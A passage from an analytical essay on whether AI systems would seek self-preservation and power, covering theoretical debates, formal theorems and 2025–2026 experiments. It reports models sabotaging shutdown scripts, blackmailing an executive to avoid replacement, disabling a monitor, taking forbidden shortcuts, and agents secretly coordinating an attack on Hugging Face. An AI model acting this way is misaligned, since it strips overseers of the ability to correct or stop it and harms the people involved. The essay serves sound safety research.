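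Russell replied that pressing the button is the best solution in the model as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also an outcome people want to avoid. Zador has a good point that killing isn't always the best way for a machine to protect itself, and (b) doesn't imply that it is. But he concedes (b) with his force field example, since the robot behind the force field is protecting itself without any evolved drive to do so.

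The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, later complained that both sides had missed the real issue, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given an agent's environment and our beliefs about its objective. A toy model can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

Pinker called (b) fallacious in the Future of Life Institute conversation. He summarised it as the claim that an intelligent system must maximise its own survival "at all costs", since it can't achieve anything if it doesn't exist. As counterexamples, he said that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee will sting someone even though it dies as a result, because its programming serves the colony.

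The iPhone doesn't choose actions by predicting how they will affect a goal, so (b) doesn't apply to it. The bee is a better example, but it behaves like the plain prover with a superior successor, giving up its existence when that serves its designed purpose. The bee is a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed system must preserve itself, but that claim is stronger than (b). Pinker also observed that nobody would buy a phone that whined and refused orders as its battery ran down. Customers do put pressure on designers to remove self-protection, but only when it shows before they buy.

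LeCun's answers in the Facebook discussion were more varied. One was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. That matches the last row of the table and is true of a robot whose job is completely finished, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to turn the robot off while it is still fetching the coffee.

He also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. But an orangutan that lives alone may have little to gain from dominating others, and fighting is dangerous. It could be holding back because domination doesn't serve its goals, and then its behaviour wouldn't show how strongly an animal pursues subgoals that do serve its goals.

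LeCun's remaining answers are about safeguards. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent not to have a way of adding more terms later. He argued that even a very intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person. If all this failed, he said, a second machine built solely to neutralise the first would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He insisted that he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in a world where brilliant engineers set moronic objectives.

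By this stage LeCun had stopped relying on evolution. When he compared safeguards to a car's brakes, he accepted that a machine without them could be dangerous. This position is much better than the one in the article, but it depends on designers being competent, and a machine's lack of evolved drives doesn't support it.

### Whether designers would get the goals right

Pinker makes a similar second argument. He says the disaster scenarios are self-refuting because they require designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that is brilliant at engineering but misunderstands what people meant. Pinker considers satisfying conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intentions to be part of intelligence. In 2020 he told Russell that an optimiser pursuing a single goal would be "self-evidently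 unintelligent".

This fits badly with Pinker's own first argument. If being smart is different from wanting something, then a machine can understand exactly what its makers meant without wanting to do it, like Yudkowsky's proof-seeking machine. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good behaviour if Pinker defines it narrowly, as skill in reaching goals. He could make the guarantee hold by defining intelligence broadly enough to include sensible goals, but then nobody can assume that engineers will build an intelligent machine before they build a powerful one.

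Russell answered that the number of goals doesn't matter, since several goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures. A designer might list a thousand things that people care about and leave out a million. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, for example, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser will often push something unlisted to an extreme if that gains a little more of what is listed.

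He was also doubtful about testing. He pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuitry. To test a machine that acts in the world, engineers would also have to anticipate how the world would respond. Pinker replied that the same unpredictability would keep a machine from becoming as powerful as the scenarios require. That is a fair objection to scenarios in which every step of a takeover goes as planned, but a machine can do serious damage without perfect foresight.

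In the Facebook discussion, LeCun argued that organisations can correct their mistakes. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his own point, because a large company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both are right about the example, since Facebook chose a bad objective and later changed it, and the software could not prevent the change.

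A machine that planned ahead might have both a reason and a way to resist changes to its objective. When engineers add a term to a machine's objective, they in effect replace the machine with a successor that has a different goal, and both provers in the table resist that. LeCun expected machines to be easier to control than people because engineers can modify a machine's firmware directly. That holds as long as the machine can't stop them or its original objective gives it a reason to accept the change. He accurately described the remaining disagreement as one about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with bad objectives that people can't modify.

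Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. But Russell told Pinker in 2020 that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get early warnings and restrict further development if they couldn't make it safe.

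### Statements from 2025 and 2026

LeCun also argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without referring to the objective or looking for new ways to achieve it. This was a reasonable description of most AI at the time. But as Chin notes, language-model agents now have access to files, email and programming tools, and researchers have begun testing whether such agents resist shutdown.

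Russell has become more worried. In a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, the interviewer recalls Russell saying four years earlier that the existential threat was not a "visceral fear". Russell now says, "It feels quite a lot closer."

After the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker (2026) restated his position in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He accepts that the dangers of AI are real but argues that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. According to a Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), he still thinks that people who tell stories about paperclip maximisers confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them.

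*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes another of Pinker's arguments, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that this trend continue past the human level. This disagreement is about machines' capabilities, and resolving it in either man's favor wouldn't settle what machines would have reason to do.

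Pinker returned to the subject that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay on intelligence, altruism and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. In a podcast with the sceptic Michael Shermer, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), he also discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

Pinker has also changed which dangers he takes seriously. According to IT之家, they now include bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack constraints. For the agents, he recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. He could hold this view without accepting (b), since an agent can do harm by mistake or through misuse. But the view is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine is safe because it never evolved, because unconstrained agents didn't evolve either.

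## Whether "useful for most goals" means "likely to be pursued"

An AI with a reason to protect itself may not act on it, because it may have a better reason to do something else. The convergence argument outweighs the 2001 reassurance about selfishness only if it predicts what AIs will do, and Bostrom's thesis moves from usefulness to that prediction in a single word. He says certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals, "implying" that many agents are likely to pursue them.

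The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if something is useful for most goals, an agent isn't necessarily likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. People blur this difference when they say that an AI "will be incentivised" to get something, which may mean either that the AI would be better off having it or that pursuing it would be worth the sacrifices and risks.

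Some people have told Gallow that the costs would be lower for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so they are already assuming something about the AI's desires. That seems only partly right, because a machine that can earn a fortune in an afternoon gives up less of whatever else it wants to do than a person who needs a whole career to earn one.

Another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that how far an agent will go in pursuing something matters too. He wants his monthly salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world. Showing that AIs will often seek some power therefore doesn't show that they will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently.

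### What the theorems prove

Two groups of researchers have tried to express the convergence claim mathematically. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into separate regions, with people living in one of them. An agent can act in every region, but some actions need resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state.

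Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the people's region. It can score 40 units elsewhere without using anything from that region, or 47 if it takes the region's energy. Taking the energy must also yield more energy than it uses, as a solar panel does when it collects more than its makers used to build it. Every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region, since a strategy that leaves it alone scores at most 40.

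The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region. Let *u* be the best it can do elsewhere without the region's resources, *V* what it can do elsewhere with them, and *d* the largest difference that the state of the region could make to its utility. It is certain to take resources when

*V* > *u* + *d*

In the example, that means whenever *d* is below 7.

An agent that cares more than this may still be unsafe to live with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a string of zeros and ones. The agent wants ones. It can burn a digit to get energy, or spend energy to turn a zero into a one. If it doesn't care about a region, and there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, it burns all the region's digits or all but one. If it does care, it burns nearly all of them or turns them into ones. In both cases, people who liked their region's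 mixture of zeros and ones would lose it.

The model also counts against the suggestion that powerful machines would leave people alone because space has so much more to offer. An agent that can collect energy in space can also collect it on Earth, where each square metre of land gets roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. It would leave Earth alone only if taking this energy required more resources than the energy was worth.

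These results depend on an agent that always finds the best strategy. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent, and the model includes other agents only as far as the agent can predict them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what such an agent would do if its goals gave too little weight to people, but not how many goals give people too little weight.

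Alex Turner had complained that both LeCun and Russell ignored the question of how common power-seeking would be. He and several colleagues tried to answer it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They used Markov decision processes, the kind of model in Russell's coffee example, but instead of choosing particular rewards, they asked which actions would be best under most ways of assigning them.

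In a simple example, an agent can go left to one end state or right to either of two, and it stays forever in the one it chooses. The end states are worth 9, 4 and 1, but nobody knows which is which. Of the six ways to assign the values, two put the 9 on the left and four put it on the right. If each assignment is equally likely, the best end state is on the right two times in three. If going left means being switched off and there are 99 end states on the right, staying on is the best choice 99 times in 100.

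The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment of rewards makes left better, exchanging the left-hand reward with one on the right produces an assignment that makes right better, so left cannot be better in more than half of the assignments. The same reasoning applies in larger environments if the options in one direction include a copy of the options in the other. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player caught by a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of rewarding those states make it best to avoid immediate death, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

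Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over the possible rewards. If each end state is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, a position that leads to only one has a power of 1/2. A position that offers a choice of two has a power of 2/3, the average value of the better one. (This matches the two-in-three chance at the fork only by coincidence.)

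Going where there is more power isn't always best for most goals, because power is measured as an average across goals, and a few goals that benefit enormously can raise it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their results about shutdown also concern an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no reason to prefer a path because it leads to more end states later.

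They also acknowledge that the theorems cover optimal behaviour in environments with a finite number of states, while trained systems are rarely optimal and usually can't observe everything that matters. The idea that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. They concede, too, that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so a real AI's goals wouldn't be a random draw.

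### Goals drawn at random

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom expected. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and gives every way the world might turn out a random number for how much she would like it. He then asks whether she is more likely to choose a given act than if she picked at random. With five options, picking at random gives each a 20% chance, so a 21% chance would count as a bias.

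Gallow finds that Sia has three biases. She tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, because a gamble over many outcomes usually averages out to something middling and so is seldom the best of many options. She also tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to favour acts that give her more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, and says we shouldn't think her more likely than not to choose acts that promote them.

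The bias towards later choices is much like the result at the fork, where one plan begins by going left and two begin by going right. If each plan is equally likely to be best, there is a two-in-three chance that the best plan begins by going right. But an act that leaves many choices open may also leave more to chance, and there is a bias against such acts. In comments on an online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says he has "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular decision of this kind. Keeping options open can also mean accepting shutdown, as it might for the chess robot that would be shut down only for an overnight repair.

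Gallow admits that his way of assigning probabilities to desires is open to objection, and it seems to be the weak point of his argument. A random set of desires might rank one world very highly and another near the bottom, even if the two differ only in where one leaf fell. The goals that worried Omohundro and Bostrom are more regular. A machine that wants paperclips prefers almost any world with more of them, so the old argument that it would seek survival and resources still applies. But Gallow is right to reply to critics that anyone who says "most goals" needs to say which goals they are counting and how likely each one is.

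In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, the mathematician Clark (2026) tries to avoid counting goals. Clark considers an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being overruled. Like Russell's coffee robot, such an AI would gain from anything that made people less likely to stop it, other things being equal, whether its goal was to make paperclips or compute digits of pi.

This shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, and Clark concedes that it isn't a prediction. The incentive can even reverse if the AI is unsure what its goal should be and expects people to know better than it does.

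Another partial defence, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), argues that there is "something importantly right" about treating power as a convergent goal. It offers several formal definitions of power and shows that each fits the idea to some degree. It also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, if an AI had to choose between a large data centre and a government's trust, which was more useful could depend entirely on its other goals, in which case knowing that it seeks power wouldn't help predict its choice.

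### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad argues that the results of Turner and colleagues depend too much on how the world is divided into states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem shows that most reward functions favour going there. A small change to the fork has a similar effect. If we divide the left-hand state into three, according to whether the switched-off machine's fan is stopped, slow or fast, there are three end states on the left and two on the right, so the best one is now on the left three times in five.

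We would not expect an AI to become safer just because it has more ways to be idle. The natural reply is that a sensible AI would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the counting argument, because the prediction now depends on what the AI values. The convergence claim can still be supported, since most tasks people want done require a working machine, but that support comes from the nature of the tasks rather than from the theorem.

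He also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. That likelihood depends on how an agent came to have its values, and the model doesn't include learning.

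Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for learning. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to perform perfectly in training. These functions can differ completely in situations that training didn't cover. For any function that favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for another state not covered in training produces an equally likely function that favours staying on, provided the AI is patient enough. If there are many such states, shutdown becomes very unlikely.

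Thorstad replies that models learn more from training than this implies. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one, because it has learned something general about theft. He is right that the reward functions are not all equally likely. But a system can also learn the wrong general lesson. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue the keys as a goal too. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

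He thinks more capable systems would be less prone to such mistakes, and notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is foolish. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is decent evidence that the model understands the objection, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the means, since Yudkowsky's proof-seeking machine could understand the objection too.

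### An agent with several final goals

The arguments so far mostly assume an AI has one goal, or reduce its wishes to a single score without examining what goes into it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad points out that an AI may have many final goals, and that self-preservation can help with one while harming another. To predict whether the AI will resist shutdown, we need to know what its goals are and how much weight it gives each one.

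Suppose an AI has a task that is worth 10 units to it. If it lets people shut it down, there is a 0.2 chance that someone else will finish the task. If it resists, the chance of success rises to 0.9. As far as the task is concerned, resisting gains it (0.9 − 0.2) × 10 = 7 units. But resisting also breaks an instruction, and the AI values following that instruction at 50. The totals are:

- **Comply:** 0.2 × 10 + 50 = 52
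- **Resist:** 0.9 × 10 = 9

The AI complies, although it knows that staying on would help with the task, because the gain from staying on is 7 and the harm to its other goals is 50. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in 2001 when he said that a convergent subgoal couldn't override the final goals it served.

If the AI places no value on the instruction, the comparison is 9 against 2 and it resists. It also resists if it values the instruction at 5, since 9 is more than 7. The weight doesn't have to be exactly right, though. An AI that valued the instruction at 40 when its designers wanted 50 would still comply. This supports Thorstad's complaint that people move too quickly from "misaligned" to "dangerous". He observes that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in a strict sense.

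But a weight that is large enough for one decision may be too small for another. If the task were worth 100 units, the AI would gain 70 by resisting, which is more than the 50 it assigns to obeying, so it would disobey. If it were only 10% sure the order came from someone entitled to give it, it might expect to lose only 5 by disobeying, and would resist even for the smaller task. The designers therefore have to make the weight large enough for every situation in which the AI might gain by resisting, including those that arise only after it becomes more capable.

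A shutdown request can also change what an AI believes. Suppose the AI rates a disaster at −1,000 and thinks carrying on has a 0.1% chance of causing one. The expected loss is 1 unit, less than the 7 it would gain by resisting. If an urgent request from its engineers raises its estimate to 2%, the expected loss becomes 20, and the AI has a reason to stop even if it doesn't value obedience. The request has this effect only if the AI cares about the disaster and trusts the engineers' judgement.

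Thorstad uses this point against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button isn't pressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens after the button is or isn't pressed, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad compares the AI to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog doesn't always obey, he says, but "he will not eat me". The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans. An AI would have a dog's restraint only if its makers or its training gave it that restraint.

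Designers could instead try to remove the gain from resisting. Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs of a game. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. An agent that could collect far more coins by extending the game will still choose at random between a short run and a long one. He thinks designers should have stronger evidence for catastrophic resistance before they accept such losses.

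Thorstad and Yudkowsky agree that what an AI will do depends on how much weight its final goals give to people. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect this weight to be far too small, and he is right that the theorems don't show it will be. Yudkowsky came to think that designers would have very little margin for error in setting the weight, and Thorstad's argument doesn't show that they will get it right. A wide margin would favour Thorstad, but neither the theorems nor the example can show how wide it is for a real system.

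Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare wouldn't stop an AI from manipulating the people who can overrule it. Suppose the AI adds up the welfare of eight billion people, and a hundred of them can switch it off. Even if manipulating those hundred destroyed everything good in their lives, the total would fall by only about one part in 80 million. A small improvement for everyone else could outweigh that. The calculation changes if the AI expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, because it would then lose something by taking away their ability to do so.

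## Whether AI trained on human data still lacks human selfishness

In 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about a machine whose goals programmers would design by hand. He argued that selfishness is too intricate to get into a design by accident. To make today's language models, developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. Then they train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. Programmers don't write the model's goals into it directly at any stage.

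The training text is full of people who want to live, and a network can't predict their words well without learning some pattern in what they want. It might acquire human self-concern that way, even with no evolutionary history of its own. This wouldn't refute the 2001 claim, since the selfishness would come from the human text. But the claim is much less reassuring if developers can install the trait without meaning to.

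It isn't obvious that models trained on human text have acquired human selfishness. A model can predict a murderer's lines in a novel without acquiring a murderer's motives, and the same text also describes selfless people, such as martyrs and devoted nurses.

### Where self-protection could come from

A language model could protect itself because it reasons that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. It could also be imitating what a person, or a robot in a story, would do in its position. Or training or the market could have selected for self-protecting behaviour.

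Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the broadest argument from selection in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that competition between companies and armies would create the conditions for natural selection among AIs, which would favour those that deceive people and gain power. The evolutionary argument for unselfish machines never covered AIs that are themselves subject to natural selection.

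Selection within training works on a smaller scale. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 training tasks, and a safeguard would stop it from finishing 50 of them. A version that gets round the safeguard can earn up to 50 more rewards than one that stops, and training will strengthen this behaviour unless someone penalises it. According to Chin, researchers at Palisade Research, an independent lab, suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding has had this effect, because the reward depends mainly on the final answer.

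Unlike natural selection, training adjusts a single set of numbers that all running copies of a model share, and it doesn't reward a copy's survival unless that survival improves the score. Training should therefore produce persistence at tasks more readily than a desire to survive for its own sake.

The explanations lead to different predictions when the circumstances change:

| Change | Reasoning from the task | Imitation of human motives | Selection for getting past obstacles |
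|---|---|---|---|
| The model has already finished its task | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue | Resistance mostly stops |
| Instructions put shutdown ahead of the task | Resistance falls if the model values obedience enough | Resistance falls if the model is imitating someone obedient | Resistance falls, but a strong habit may persist |
| The successor would do the same work better | The model gives way | The model may still object | No clear prediction |
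| The successor has a different goal | The model resists | The model may resist | The model resists if the change blocks its task |

The explanations also overlap. Reinforcement learning may have led a model to pursue its task strongly enough to reason that it must stay on, and the model may also be imitating a character who reasons that way. This makes it easier to show by experiment what currently drives a model's behaviour than where that drive came from.

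### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade ran its best-known tests in May 2025 and published more in October. It gave models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. According to Thorstad, Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

Chin reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 runs with an instruction to allow the shutdown. The later work covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) gives the highest rate of resistance as 97%, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. When Palisade stated more strongly that shutdown overrode every other instruction, most models resisted less, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered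 about 90% of the time.

Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He accepts that some leading systems may resist in some situations, but he doesn't think this shows that future systems would resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe.

A model reasoning from its task would behave as o3 did, because it still had problems to solve, and so would a model with a trained habit of getting past obstacles. Palisade also found that models resisted more when it told them they would never run again. That resembles a human fear of death, but a model whose only goal was to solve its maths problems would also have a reason to resist, because a permanent shutdown removes any chance of finishing them later.

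### What happened when the instructions were clearer

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) tests a simpler explanation, that the models didn't know which instruction came first. The investigators rebuilt Palisade's environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions:

| What the investigators told Gemini | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
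| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The investigators counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately requested the next problem. Attempts to save its work or submit its answers early counted as failures to comply, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

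OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs each, both with the clearer instructions and when the shutdown came after the task. In the version with an advance warning, Gemini's written reasoning after each failure to comply mentioned finishing its task or keeping its progress. We would expect all of these results if the models were reasoning from the task they were given. The last row of the table is especially useful because the instructions there didn't give shutdown any special priority, and Gemini had nothing left to finish.

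The wipe-and-replacement result doesn't rule out a wish to survive, because Gemini's very clear instruction to comply could have hidden a weaker wish of that kind. If a model puts a value of 50 on following a clear instruction and 5 on its own survival, it will comply every time, and its behavior won't reveal that it values survival at all. A better test would let a model finish its task, give it no instruction about priorities, and then tell it that it faced a wipe and replacement. A model that cared only about the task would have no reason to object.

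A run of 1,000 successes also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a true failure rate of 0.3% would produce such a run about one time in twenty. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that the wording would work everywhere. When its investigators tried Palisade's clarified instructions in Google DeepMind's environment, they worked less well than the investigators' own instructions.

Gemini may not have treated the threat as real either. When it failed to comply without an advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of runs. When it failed to comply after a warning, which happened less often, the figure was 89%. If a model treats getting around a shutdown as a puzzle to solve, its behavior is weak evidence of what it would do if the shutdown were real.

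A commenter on the study thought it had missed the point. The commenter argued that the models do recognise that staying on is useful, but for now care more about explicit instructions. Developers can forbid one such behaviour at a time, the commenter said, but they can't list every convergent instrumental goal in a prompt, and longer training on extended tasks was likely to strengthen the reasoning. One of the investigators replied that a model can reason that shutdown would prevent it from completing a particular task without having acquired a general tendency to preserve itself. The experiment supports the investigator's account of what Gemini was doing, but the commenter is right that Omohundro's argument needs only reasoning about shutdown in particular tasks, repeated across many of them.

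### Blackmail and retraining

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several companies. As Chin describes them, each model had an ordinary business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that day and was having an affair. The researchers had closed off the less harmful ways of achieving the goal. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Mao puts the rate at 96% for Claude Opus 4.

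According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the study's controls, either a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans or a threat of replacement could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved ethically.

The effect of a goal conflict supports the explanation that the model was reasoning from its task. The effect of a threat alone is harder to explain that way. If the replacement would have carried on the same work, a model whose only goal was that work should have accepted being replaced, as the plain prover did for a better successor with the same goal. The model might have predicted that its successor would do the job less well. Imitation is at least as good an explanation, since a secret affair, a deadline and an incriminating email make a familiar plot in which readers expect blackmail to come next.

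However, the models may have been doing more than playing along with a story. Chin reports that Claude blackmailed much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test. This is evidence against the idea that it misbehaved because it knew nothing was at stake. Imitation is still possible, because a model could take the situation seriously and respond in a way it had learned from stories.

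Apollo Research, which examines models for deceptive behaviour, ran an earlier test on OpenAI's o1 model. According to Chin, o1 tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5% of runs when its goal was strongly worded, and in less than 1% without the strong wording. The difference is consistent with the model reasoning about how to complete its task, although dramatic wording might also lead a model to imitate a more ruthless character.

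Anthropic later concluded that the blackmail originally came from imitating internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to a company statement in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company said its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

This explanation attributes Claude's behavior to stories about machines, perhaps including the kind of film Yudkowsky complained about in 2001, rather than to an inherited human instinct. The distinction affects the remedy, because developers could filter out stories about murderous computers far more easily than they could remove every trace of the human wish to live.

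The company's follow-up study is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Chin reports that training on AI safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Training on text can therefore greatly reduce the behaviour, but this is weak evidence that text caused it. Such training might strengthen a model's tendency to avoid blackmail enough to outweigh any reason for blackmail, whether that reason came from stories or from the task.

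Anthropic's researchers have also found misconduct with no obvious connection to survival. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Chin takes these failures as signs of the old motive, to defend an aim or get past an obstacle, expressed in new ways. That seems doubtful for the whistleblower coaching, since a model that coaches a whistleblower isn't obviously protecting itself or completing an assignment, and may be acting on a different value.

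### Tests from 2026 that separate the causes

If AI models misbehave because they imitate thrillers, they should behave better in ordinary office work. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, therefore used seven routine computer jobs, such as finishing an analysis before a virtual machine closed or stopping a cost-control system from ending a training run. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls. The researchers varied whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it was useful, how much was at stake and whether the official procedure worked. They ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of every job, for 1,680 runs in total.

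The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about 57 of these, and the other eight models took it in about 29 of their 1,344 runs, or roughly 2%. The rate rose most when the official procedure couldn't succeed and the shortcut was the only way to finish. It was then 15.7 percentage points above the matching baseline, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect, and neither did certain changes in framing.

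The models broke the rules mostly when they needed to, which is good evidence that they were reasoning from the task, but a habit of getting past obstacles would produce the same pattern. The experiment is also only partly about self-preservation, since some of the shortcuts kept a machine or a training run going while others took money or computing capacity. Three of the seven jobs produced about 85% of the cases.

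*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model favours itself, by looking for inconsistent decisions. As Mao explains the method, a model decides whether a company should replace one AI system with another. In one version the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the candidate to replace it. A model shows bias if it invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement.

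The company's task can't justify that inconsistency, because the better system is the same in both versions. The test therefore helps distinguish a model that values its work from one that values itself. But it can't show where a bias came from. A model might also argue for the side researchers assigned it, as a lawyer would, without having a preference about the outcome.

Training a model on text in which an AI argues for its own survival can make the model do the same. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trains models on short exchanges in which an AI defends its continued operation, for instance by pointing out that a shutdown would lose unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. It then has a second AI question the models in 36 new scenarios, for up to eight turns each, and a third score them from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The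 version of the training that used rewritten answers had the strongest effect. In an example that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own survival but didn't refuse or deceive anyone. But these arguments are far less concentrated in ordinary training text, and arguing against a shutdown is very different from sabotaging one.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea to the first stage of training. According to its subtitle, discussion of AI causes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". The training data includes science fiction about AI and technical papers about AIs that scheme and deceive. Models can absorb general statements and later act on them, so a model trained on enough statements that AIs resist shutdown may start to resist it. Most of a model's training happens at this stage, and the study suggests that later training may have trouble overwriting tendencies acquired so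 early. If so, the long debate about convergent instrumental goals may have made its predictions slightly more likely to come true.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The experiments so far put a model in a situation researchers designed to tempt it. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days. Two of the researchers were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of the same internal research model.

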